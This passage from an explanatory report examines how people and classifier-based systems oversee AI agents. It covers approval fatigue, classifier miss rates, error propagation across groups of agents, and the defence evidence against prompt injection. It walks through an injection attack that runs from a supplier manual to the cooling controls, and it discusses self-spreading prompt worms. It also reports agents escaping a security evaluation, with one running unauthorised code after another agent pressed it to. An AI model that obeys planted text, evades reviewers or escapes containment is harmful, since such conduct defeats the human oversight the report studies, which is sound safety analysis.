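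Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company, about how they supervise coding agents. Much of the supervision took place before the agent started work, when developers set limits and planned the job with it. They then watched it run and reviewed the result. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

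### Why people miss errors

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator still has to take over when something unusual happens. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

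Later research identified several problems with how people oversee automated systems. Complacency means people monitor a system less closely because it usually works. Loss of situation awareness means they no longer know what the system is doing or why, so they can't judge its next step. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion over their own judgement, especially if they see it before forming a view. For example, an engineer who reads "fan motor failing, replace?" starts from the agent's diagnosis, whereas one who reads the raw temperatures has to make their own.

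Complacency can develop within an afternoon, while an engineer might take years to forget how a failing fan sounds. Experiments with agents have so far tested mainly the short-term effects.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and a coding agent to help. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks. The participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. For 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

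In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the compulsory check, but often what they did could not have exposed the defect. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would. Some participants produced the evidence they needed but misread it. Those who caught a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, while those who missed it spent 5.8.

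An obvious failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible one, but only one of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. The second group had only six people, so this result is tentative, but if it holds, people will check a reliable agent less because it is reliable.

Feedback may help. Participants fixed 28 per cent of hidden defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had performed. Some of that gain probably came from realising that the tasks contained traps. Programming skill also helped, but frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference. Success rates ranged from 8 to 75 per cent depending on the defect, so the overall rate is of little use for predicting how a particular job will go.

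A clearer display doesn't necessarily make people more accurate at checking an agent's work. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 people supervise an agent that browses the web. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a further test, 12 people found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer. Across the studies, people often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable.

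### How much people supervise agents in practice

In a February 2026 study, Anthropic measured supervision of agents in everyday use. It randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through its public API and had Claude judge each call from the surrounding text. It also studied whole Claude Code sessions, which show how a user's habits change.

| What Anthropic measured | Result |
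|---|---|
| Tool calls with a person apparently involved | 73% |
| The same, on the simplest tasks | 87% |
| The same, on complex tasks | 67% |
| Tool calls that appeared irreversible | 0.8% |
| Claude Code sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% for new users, over 40% by about 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupted | About 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones |

The 73 per cent is an upper bound on human involvement, and doesn't mean that a person approved each call. When Anthropic checked Claude's judgements by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it said nobody was involved, but it sometimes said a person was involved when nobody was. At least 27 per cent of the calls, or about 270,000, therefore seem to have run without a person involved, though Anthropic could not observe whether customers had somebody review the results later.

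Complex tasks got less supervision than simpler ones, even though they need more. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users, who give agents more freedom, may bring the harder tasks.

Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users watch actively. That is plausible, but experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90 per cent of turns run without interruption. Counting interruptions also doesn't show whether people interrupted when it mattered. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the increase in auto-approval may come from users changing a setting they never liked.

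The sample covers one company's models, and software engineering made up nearly half of it. An agent that made a thousand calls counted a thousand times. Anthropic also couldn't distinguish real actions from tests, so some of the riskiest calls may have had no consequences.

Newer figures from Anthropic suggest that people now approve fewer agent actions themselves. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips permission prompts. OpenAI found something similar among its own staff. A sizeable minority of users had pre-approved every command that begins with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

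### How many reviewers it would take

Suppose a company runs 200 agents that each make 30 tool calls an hour, and a person needs 20 seconds to review a call. The total is

200 × 30 × 20 = 120,000 seconds,

or about 33 hours of work every hour. The company would need 33 people reviewing without a break, and more to cover nights and holidays.

If people reviewed only irreversible calls, and these made up 0.8 per cent of all calls, as in Anthropic's sample, they would review 48 an hour. At 20 seconds each, that would take 16 minutes, which one person could manage alongside other work.

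The saving is large enough to make selective review attractive, but it depends on generous assumptions. Something has to pick out the 48 calls, and if it missed one in six, eight irreversible actions an hour would run unread. The 0.8 per cent also comes from a sample full of programming, where people can undo most changes. Agents that buy parts or send messages to tenants would make irreversible calls much more often.

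Reversible actions can still cause harm. A temperature setting is easy to change back, but the wrong one can spoil a room full of medicines. Calls that are harmless individually can also cause harm in combination. One agent might look up a tenant's address, another might add it to a report, and a third might send the report to a contractor. A reviewer who saw only the last step might not know that the report contained the address.

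Twenty seconds may also be far too short. The people who caught hidden defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment took 10.8 minutes. That covered a whole programming task, including the repair, so it is a high estimate for one call. But if each of the 48 calls needed that long, the company would again need nearly nine full-time reviewers.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97 per cent. Anthropic attributes much of this to approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. The acceptance rate alone doesn't prove that, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly every request if nearly every request were safe.

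A better test of human approval is to slip in a dangerous command. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

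Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, the software it had built to replace these prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. Testers had refused only six of the commands it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, barely more than auto mode alone.

The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, and Anthropic was testing its own product. A manager spending the company's money would probably read more carefully. But low stakes alone can't easily explain the decline over a session, since the stakes were the same at the start.

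### A classifier instead of a person

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the feature in March as an option for some customers. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, the product's documentation, it is now the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. A classifier, here a second language model that decides whether to allow an action, takes the place of the person at the prompt. An action passes through up to four steps:

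1. Ordinary software lets through actions that only read files and most edits inside the project's own folder. It also applies any narrow permissions the user has set, but suspends broad ones such as "any Python program".
2. For most other actions, the classifier gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If the answer is to block, the classifier considers the action again and reasons about it in writing first.
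4. If it still decides to block, the agent receives the refusal and can look for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

In the original design, the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own explanations or the results of its tools. An agent therefore can't persuade the classifier that an action is safe, and text on a malicious web page can't reach it directly. The current documentation describes broadly the same inputs, plus the user's standing project instructions.

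Anthropic tested the classifier on real calls from its own staff, on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Quick stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

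The second stage makes the product bearable to use but less safe. For a company whose agents make 6,000 calls an hour, the quick stage alone would wrongly block about 510, while both stages together would wrongly block about 24. The two stages together also let through more than twice as many overreaching actions as the quick stage alone. Anthropic chose the balance that suits programmers, but a company whose agents run pumps might prefer more interruptions.

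The 17 per cent is a rough estimate because it is based on only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. A manager who tells the building agent to "sort out the cooling" hasn't agreed to a new compressor, but a classifier could mistake the instruction for consent.

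Anthropic has since worked on the classifier with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which attacked it with artificial examples. The miss rate on those fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

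In an unattended run, no one is available for step 4. Anthropic originally had such runs stop after repeated blocked actions. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. An agent that can't order the motor might therefore spend the rest of the night looking for another way to cool the building.

### When the order comes from another agent

The classifier decides what is allowed largely by reading the user's messages. This causes a problem with subagents, because the orchestrator's instructions take the place of a user's request. Suppose the manager asks the building agent to find out why the cooling is failing, and the agent tells a subagent to order a motor. In the subagent's conversation, buying the motor looks like a user's request, although no person asked for it.

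Claude Code checks the instruction before the subagent starts, while the manager's actual words are still available for comparison, and can block the handover. It then checks each of the subagent's actions as it happens, under the same rules that apply to the orchestrator. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did, in case text the subagent read had misled it. If that review finds a problem, the orchestrator still gets the subagent's report, with a warning attached. The classifier also reviews messages that Claude sends to other agents.

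The final check can't undo anything. If the subagent has already ordered the motor, the orchestrator learns only that something may have gone wrong. The first check works only because one product holds both conversations. A supplier's agent receives the purchasing agent's message without the manager's original request, so a classifier on the supplier's side can't compare the two.

### What the text of a command leaves out

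A classifier that judges commands by their text can miss what they do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, a standard command that normally deletes temporary files. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, so it can also destroy the source code. A person who approves the command without opening that file is no better able to judge it than the classifier.

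Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks with harm hidden in this way and paired each with a harmless version that used the same request and command. Under Claude Code's auto mode, harm occurred in 62.7 per cent of the dangerous tasks. They ran auto mode with a different classifier model from the one Anthropic uses and designed the tasks to expose this weakness, so the figure doesn't describe normal use.

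Caper runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, records what changes, and shows a short report to a separate model. If that model objects, Caper restores the copy to its earlier state. Inside Claude Code, this reduced the share of harmed tasks to 6.9 per cent. Predicting the effects was much less useful than observing them. In a separate comparison, a model shown predicted effects allowed little harm but blocked 61.8 per cent of the harmless twins, compared with 1 per cent for a model shown observed effects.

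The method needs something safe to try the command on. A company can run a database change on a copy, but it can't place a trial order with a supplier. For equipment, the nearest equivalent is a simulator, like the one NASA's engineers used to check the commands for their Mars rover.

*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes the classifier used by Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool. The classifier is a small agent that can open and search files before it decides, so it could read the project file behind `make clean`. But a file can contain text written to mislead the classifier, a risk Anthropic's design avoids by withholding tool results.

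OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex, its coding agent, checks only actions that would leave the sandbox, an isolated area where the agent can work freely. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, so a person had to answer three questions instead of 720.

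| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the classifier reviews | Most actions beyond reading and editing project files | Requests to act outside the sandbox | Actions that existing permissions and the sandbox don't cover |
| Can it open files to investigate? | No, in the published design | Not stated | Yes |
| Share of reviewed actions it blocks | Not stated | About 1% | About 4% |
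| Harmful actions it misses | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of artificial cases of overreach | Not stated |

The miss rates come from different tests, so they don't show which product is safer. Cursor tested its classifier on 6,122 labelled examples from about 12 hours of its developers' work, plus artificial dangerous cases. It also ran cases repeatedly to find any that the classifier allowed on some runs and blocked on others. About 7 per cent of conversations now include an interruption, which suggests the product is convenient, but without a miss rate customers can't tell how many dangerous actions it allows.

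OpenAI's reviewer never examines what happens inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent hiding its intentions could do harm there, or write a request that looks innocent. They also found cases in which someone could mislead the reviewer into approving a command.

### Should an agent ever be fully autonomous?

In 2025, Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, and her co-authors argued that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents because, in Anthropic's summary, "risk scales with autonomy". But Anthropic thinks it is enough that people can intervene when it matters.

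Neither Anthropic nor Mitchell and colleagues (2026) defend the approval prompt. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting agents act alone within set limits and having people review related actions together. They disagree with Anthropic about how useful a person's ability to intervene is once that person has stopped doing the work. Anthropic's evidence is that experienced users interrupt more often, but it doesn't know whether those interruptions caught the worst mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues draw on decades of research on automation, though much of their evidence about language models comes from self-reports or from other activities, such as writing essays. A company could test this by planting faults over several months and comparing how many different groups of supervisors catch.

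Mitchell and colleagues recommend planted faults as a routine precaution, along with breaks, rotating staff and regular practice without AI. They also suggest having people record their own view before they see the agent's. For the cooling unit, an engineer would write down a diagnosis from the temperatures before reading the agent's recommendation, "replace the fan motor". These measures take time, and the paper acknowledges that monitoring how carefully people review can turn into workplace surveillance.

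The paper also answers the objection that better-behaved models will make human oversight unnecessary. Companies often train models on people's approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward smooth explanations over correct actions, and the models will get better at winning approval. This is a prediction, and the paper doesn't show that it has happened to any particular agent.

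Classifiers outperformed careless human approval, which is a good reason to stop asking people about every command but a much weaker reason to remove people altogether. The classifiers were compared with tired testers clicking through prompts, not with an engineer who had ten minutes and the right evidence. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

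## How errors and planted instructions pass from system to system

If a subagent misreads a sensor log, the error can lead to a mistaken order for a fan motor an hour later, even if every field in the order is correct. In a long chain of steps, at least one mistake is likely even if each step is very reliable.

### How small error rates add up

If each step succeeds with probability p, and no step affects another, the chance that all n steps succeed is pⁿ. An agent that gets 99 per cent of its steps right will complete ten steps without an error about 90 per cent of the time. For 100 steps, the figure is

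0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

or 37 per cent. To get through 100 steps cleanly 95 per cent of the time, the agent could make only about one error in 2,000 steps.

Checking helps a great deal. If a checker repairs 80 per cent of errors before the next step begins, the error rate per step falls from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and the chance of completing 100 steps with no uncorrected error rises to 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82 per cent.

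That calculation assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent of the agent's. If both run on the same model, they may misread the same log in the same way. If shared blind spots cause half of the errors and the checker never catches those, it repairs only 40 per cent of all errors, and the chance of 100 clean steps is about 55 per cent.

Retries have a similar weakness. If a connection drops one time in ten at random, one retry cuts the failure rate to one in a hundred. But if the agent has the wrong address for the supplier, every retry fails. Software also retries only the failures it detects, and *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for groups of agents, found that faulty runs often finish without any hard error signal.

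False information can also spread through a job. A bad temperature reading may end up in a log, a summary and a work order. An agent that compares all three will find that they agree, but only because they all come from one faulty sensor.

When errors cluster like this, pⁿ can underestimate the share of jobs completed without error. If one bad reading spoils every step of one job in 100, each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, but 99 jobs in 100 have no errors. The spoiled job is harder to catch, though, because its records all agree with one another.

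### Where groups of agents fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines more than 1,600 records of runs from seven frameworks for building groups of agents. Failure rates ranged from 41 to 86.7 per cent. The paper identifies 14 kinds of failure in three groups.

Some failures came from the system's design, such as unclear roles or missing limits. For example, the purchasing agent's instructions may not say that it needs a confirmed diagnosis before it orders. Others arose when agents misunderstood each other or worked from different information. The building agent might cancel the repair while the purchasing agent is still bargaining for the motor. The rest involved poor checking, as when an agent closes a repair job without testing whether the air is cool again.

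The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, so the failure rates are out of date. The kinds of failure should last longer, because even a better model can't follow a limit it was never given. Fixes that Cemri and colleagues tried raised success by 9.4 and 15.6 percentage points, which is useful, but many failures remained. High failure rates also don't show that using several agents caused the failures, since a single agent might have failed at the same tasks.

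### When several agents do better than one

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the same tools, instructions and computing budget, and varied the number of agents and how they were organised. In one arrangement, agents worked alone and software joined their answers without comparing them. In another, an orchestrator assigned and checked the work. In a third, the agents debated. A hybrid arrangement combined an orchestrator with direct messages between subagents.

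The table shows a single agent's average score on each task and the relative change in that score with the best and worst group arrangements.

| Task | One agent | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% (orchestrator) | +57% (separate agents) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% (debate) | −35% (separate agents) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% (debate) | −11% (separate agents) |
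| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% (separate agents) | −19% (orchestrator) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (separate agents) |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (separate agents) |

Across all 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, the average change from using a group was −0.3 per cent, but the effect varied greatly between tasks. In financial analysis, one agent can read company filings while another reads the news and a third studies operations. Planning in Minecraft is harder to divide. A single agent built one item in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the item. A group assigned the recipe to one agent, a check of an inventory that everyone could already see to a second, and the only necessary work to a third.

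In the office building, agents can easily divide up the work of asking ten suppliers for a price, but not the work of diagnosing a fault, choosing a part and ordering it, because each of those steps depends on the one before.

The equal budget put groups at a disadvantage because they spent part of it on messages. A group with an orchestrator took about 28 turns per task, compared with seven for one agent. A company willing to pay more might get better results from a group. But Kim and colleagues found that groups rarely helped once a single agent scored above about 45 per cent, and this was their most robust result. Models have improved since then, so if the pattern holds, groups will be worth using on fewer of these tasks. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a similar finding from a 2026 study by Xu and colleagues, in which single agents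 with the same tools and information often matched or beat groups at a much lower cost.

Kim and colleagues report that separate agents amplify errors 17.2 times, and groups with an orchestrator 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents produced. They don't measure how many more tasks fail. On average, separate agents failed 63.0 per cent of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53.4 per cent that a single agent failed. Groups with an orchestrator failed 53.7 per cent, practically the same as a single agent.

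An orchestrator reduced particular kinds of error. In 15.8 to 25.2 per cent of cases, single agents overlooked a fact established earlier, compared with 8.3 per cent for groups with an orchestrator. Hybrid groups had more routes between agents, which gave the agents more chances to misunderstand each other. Misread messages and conflicting work occurred in 12.4 per cent of cases in these groups, compared with 1.8 per cent under a plain orchestrator.

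### Tracing one false statement through a group

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how an error changes what each agent reads and writes. They ran every question twice, once normally and once with an error inserted, and had a separate model score how far each agent's inputs and outputs differed between the two runs. They used these scores to estimate how strongly each agent passes on an error.

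The method predicts the effect on the final answer by multiplying these strengths along each route through the group and adding the results. In a simplified example, if three agents work in sequence and each passes on 60 per cent of an error, about 22 per cent (0.6³) reaches the end. But if two subagents read the same faulty log and each passes on 60 per cent to the orchestrator, the contributions add up to 120 per cent. A second subagent can therefore strengthen an error if it uses the same bad source.

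Yu and colleagues tested six arrangements with three open Qwen models. Their predictions of which conditions would be most affected had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured results (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.47 for a direct statistical fit. Their method predicts how much an answer's content will change, not how likely the answer is to be wrong.

They also used the measurements to find the agent whose work had deteriorated most beyond what its inputs could explain, and gave that agent extra evidence from a search. Accuracy was on average 19 percentage points higher than without the search, and token use was 16 per cent higher. Any relevant evidence might have helped, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing the right agent. For the failing cooling unit, the equivalent would be to add a reading from a second sensor at the point where the first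 doubtful diagnosis enters the chain.

### From a supplier's manual to the cooling system

Prompt injection is text that someone plants in material an agent reads, and that the agent then follows as an instruction. Suppose the building agent sends a subagent to read a manual on the parts supplier's website. An attacker has added a sentence to the manual that presents cooling every floor to 20 degrees as a normal step before replacing the fan motor.

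| Where the sentence goes | What happens | Why nothing stops it |
|---|---|---|
| The reading subagent | It lists the false step in its summary | It has no tool that changes anything, so its owner considers it safe |
| The building agent | It adds the step to its repair plan | The summary comes from its own subagent and doesn't show who wrote the sentence |
| The temperature tool | It receives a request for 20 degrees on each floor | The credential is valid, and the tool accepts 20 to 26 degrees |
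| The floor controllers | They open the chilled-water valves | Each controller has received a permitted setpoint |

The failing unit now runs at full capacity and may break down before the new motor arrives. An engineer would have done the opposite and raised the setting to reduce the load.

If one agent had both read the manual and changed the temperature, its software could have kept the manual's text marked as external. Here the subagent rewrote the sentence, so the building agent received it as a message from a trusted agent. A filter on incoming documents doesn't inspect messages between the company's own agents. Limiting the subagent to a reading tool didn't help either, because the building agent acted on its behalf, much as in the confused deputy problem.

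A developer could make the subagent return only fixed fields, such as the part number, the voltage and the fault code. This would leave out the planted sentence, but it would also leave out a genuine warning to switch off the power first. The developer might therefore send maintenance steps to an engineer and only the fixed fields to the building agent.

### Four defences in a six-agent test

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, measured attacks on a group of six agents that analysed financial documents. They tried 14 methods of attack, each with 50 different texts, and counted an attack as successful if an agent did something outside its role. At first, the only protection was an instruction to each agent to reject unauthorised requests. The researchers then added four defences:

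- Agents sign their messages and record where the contents came from.
- Software checks text entering and leaving each agent for instructions, unexpected formats and excessive length.
- Each agent can use only the tools its role requires.
- A monitor looks for unusual patterns in who sends messages to whom.

| Route of attack | Success with instructions only | Success with all four defences |
|---|---|---|
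| The user's input | 19% | 3.8% |
| Documents and other tool results | 43% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 1.2% |
| The orchestrator's decisions | 28% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024, and report the highest rate among the three. Their headline result is an overall fall from 31.2 to 4.2 per cent. However, weighting the rates in the last column by the number of attack methods gives about 3.2 per cent, and they don't explain the difference. The attack texts were also fixed before the defences were tested, so an attacker who studied the defences and adapted would probably do better.

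Signatures alone reduced successful attacks between agents from 31 to 2.8 per cent. That is surprising, because the subagent that read the altered manual would put a valid signature on a summary that included the false step. The record of where the contents came from could help in that case if the building agent's software refused to act on steps from outside the company.

Restricting an agent's tools has a more predictable effect. An agent without a payment tool can't make a payment, however convincing the planted text is, but it can still request one from an agent that has the tool.

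### Success rates on newer models

Individual models have become much harder to attack. The table gives published results for successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus.

| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Strong attacks from the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% on one attempt, 33.6% within ten, 63% within 100 |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding in a restricted environment | None in 200 attempts |
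| Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% within 200 |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 5.5% within 15 attempts |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
| Opus 5 | Browser use | None in 129 scenarios |

The Decoder reported the Opus 4.5 results and added that attacks on rival models succeeded as often as 92 per cent of the time. The success rate for one attempt is a poor measure of risk, because attackers can keep trying. A single attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time, but 100 attempts succeeded at least once 63 per cent of the time. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance, that figure would be about 99 per cent, so some situations resisted repeated attacks.

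Opus 4.6 resisted every attack while coding, but attacks succeeded in most cases when it operated a screen, according to Anthropic's documentation of February 2026, as reported by VentureBeat. Even with extra safeguards, the attack success rate on screen tasks was 57.1 per cent after 200 attempts.

According to The Decoder, Opus 5 had the lowest attack success rate in the Gray Swan comparison, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 2.6 per cent and Fable 5 at 2.8. The improvement is large, but it doesn't show that the problem is gone. Zero successful attacks in the 129 browser scenarios would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3 per cent, even if the scenarios were independent trials. At 2 per cent, an attacker who made 15 attempts on each of 1,000 similar companies would get into about 20.

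These tests also attack one model directly. When a chain of agents spans several companies, the supplier's agent may run on an older model that is much easier to fool. Its message then reaches the purchasing agent as an ordinary price quote.

### Teaching a model which text to obey

Many defences try to separate instructions from data. One, called spotlighting, marks outside text with special tokens so that the model can recognise it. Another trains the model to follow an instruction hierarchy, which *IH-Benchmark* (2026) explains as a rule for which instruction prevails when sources of different priority conflict. The developer's rules might come first, then the user's request, then text from tools. The model should then ignore a command in a supplier's manual if it conflicts with the manager's request.

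*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that such methods reduce the risk but are not a general solution. As long as instructions and outside text share one context, the model can confuse them.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that the separation itself is the wrong goal. Their example is an email requesting a travel refund, with a statement that the head of department has approved it. The email needn't contain a command to the agent, so the agent has to judge whether the approval is real. An agent that accepts such claims will accept forged approvals, but ignoring them would mean ignoring genuine approvals too. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian therefore argue informally that no fixed rule can block every attack without also blocking some legitimate requests.

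A test used 4,200 pairs of business emails. One email in each pair falsely claimed that the AI assistant already had authority to reply, and the other made a neutral request. Two classifiers designed to detect prompt injection scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the two kinds of email apart, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The poor scores are unsurprising because the classifiers saw only the email, not what the user had asked for, but many products use them this way.

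Training a model to resist prompt injection didn't solve the problem either. When the user had asked only for a summary, an ordinary Llama model wrongly replied to 54.0 per cent of the emails that claimed authority, and the trained version replied to 88.2 per cent. In another test, neither model obeyed the planted instructions, but the trained version reported only 54.6 per cent of them to the user, compared with 89.8 per cent for the ordinary one.

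Tests that use fixed attacks can greatly underestimate how often an adaptive attacker succeeds. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built an automated attacker that kept changing the apparent circumstances of a request to get an email assistant to comply. It succeeded 96.7 per cent of the time against an assistant that had resisted more than 99 per cent of fixed attacks.

Their argument is strongest when an agent has to judge a claim from text alone. If the building agent can look up an approval in a system that outsiders can't write to, it doesn't need to judge whether an email sounds genuine. That works for payments and temperature changes, because a company can keep a record of those approvals. It doesn't help with a claim that an important client is waiting, which may be true but isn't recorded in any database.

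A model may also trust instructions from other agents too easily. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents which broke out of a security evaluation did not consistently distrust goals they received from one another. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on another company's systems. A second agent gave it a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead, and the first treated this as authorisation. Some other agents refused to take part.

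OpenAI is building training environments that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, but it hasn't published any results from this training yet. The training will have to be selective, because an agent that distrusts every other agent can't accept work from an orchestrator.

### Prompts that spread themselves

An attacker can also plant an instruction for an agent to copy the planted text into its own messages, so that each agent the text reaches passes it on. Paul and Nandy credit Lee and Tiwari with first demonstrating this among connected agents in 2024, and compare the behaviour to a computer virus. That year, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built Morris II, a demonstration worm for AI email assistants. An assistant that read an infected email included the harmful text in its replies, which other people's assistants then read.

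Such a prompt spreads if each infected agent infects, on average, more than one other. If each agent writes to ten others, that happens when more than 10 per cent of them pass the text on. At 31 per cent, one infected agent leads to about three more, and the number grows quickly. At 1.2 per cent, it leads to an average of 0.12 more, and the outbreak soon ends. Paul and Nandy measured these two rates for attacks between agents, the higher one without their defences and the lower one with them. But they counted any action outside an agent's role, and fewer agents would probably copy the text as well.

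Good but imperfect defences therefore help more against an outbreak than against a single attack, because they can stop the outbreak without stopping every copy. A well-connected agent can still undo that benefit. An orchestrator with 500 contacts could infect six of them even if only 1.2 per cent of its contacts were infected.

### The flash crash and Knight Capital

Two older failures in financial trading show how quickly errors can pass between machines. At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a US mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to a joint report by two US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, the program was set to target 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

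High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts, then began selling them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the first program sold even faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Much of the volume came from programs passing the same contracts around, though it looked like strong demand.

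At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds. That was too short for anyone to investigate the crash, but it allowed time for buyers' orders to return. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and then began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling for several minutes, some to a penny, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. Economists still disagree about how much the large sale contributed to the crash.

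On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes through a fault in its own systems. It had started using new software on its eight order servers that day, but a technician had failed to copy the new code to one of them. The new code reused an old setting, which on that server switched on a function Knight had stopped using years before. The function kept sending orders because it no longer received the count that should have stopped it, and 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades.

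The SEC's 2013 order against Knight Capital describes two missed chances to limit the damage. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm had not designed these emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which caused the old function to start on those servers too and increased the losses.

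Language-model agents can create the same kind of loop as the programs in 2010. Suppose purchasing agents for 500 buildings detect that stocks of the FM-220 motor are falling, and each orders a spare. Stocks fall further, so the agents order more. A five-second pause would not stop this loop, because it takes hours. The agents would have to wait until someone checked whether the motors were actually failing more often.

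Knight's loss shows how updates and quick repairs can go wrong. If a company gives a new tool description to 499 of its 500 building agents, the one it missed may use an old command in a new situation. Switching back to an earlier version is safe only if someone has tested that version with everything else that has changed.

The agents would act far more slowly than Knight's trading program, though. The example company's 200 agents, each making 30 tool calls an hour, would make 4,500 calls in 45 minutes, about a thousandth of the number of trades Knight made. People would therefore have more time to notice a problem. Language models may also flag an absurd order that a fixed program would simply repeat. But planted text can mislead them, which was not a risk for Knight's program.

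Futures trading in 2010 also had the advantage of running through a single exchange, which could pause every buyer and seller at once and had a record of who had traded what. Agents on the open web, such as those from 20 companies passing work to one another through A2A, have no such central point.

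## Limits, records, stop controls and legal duties

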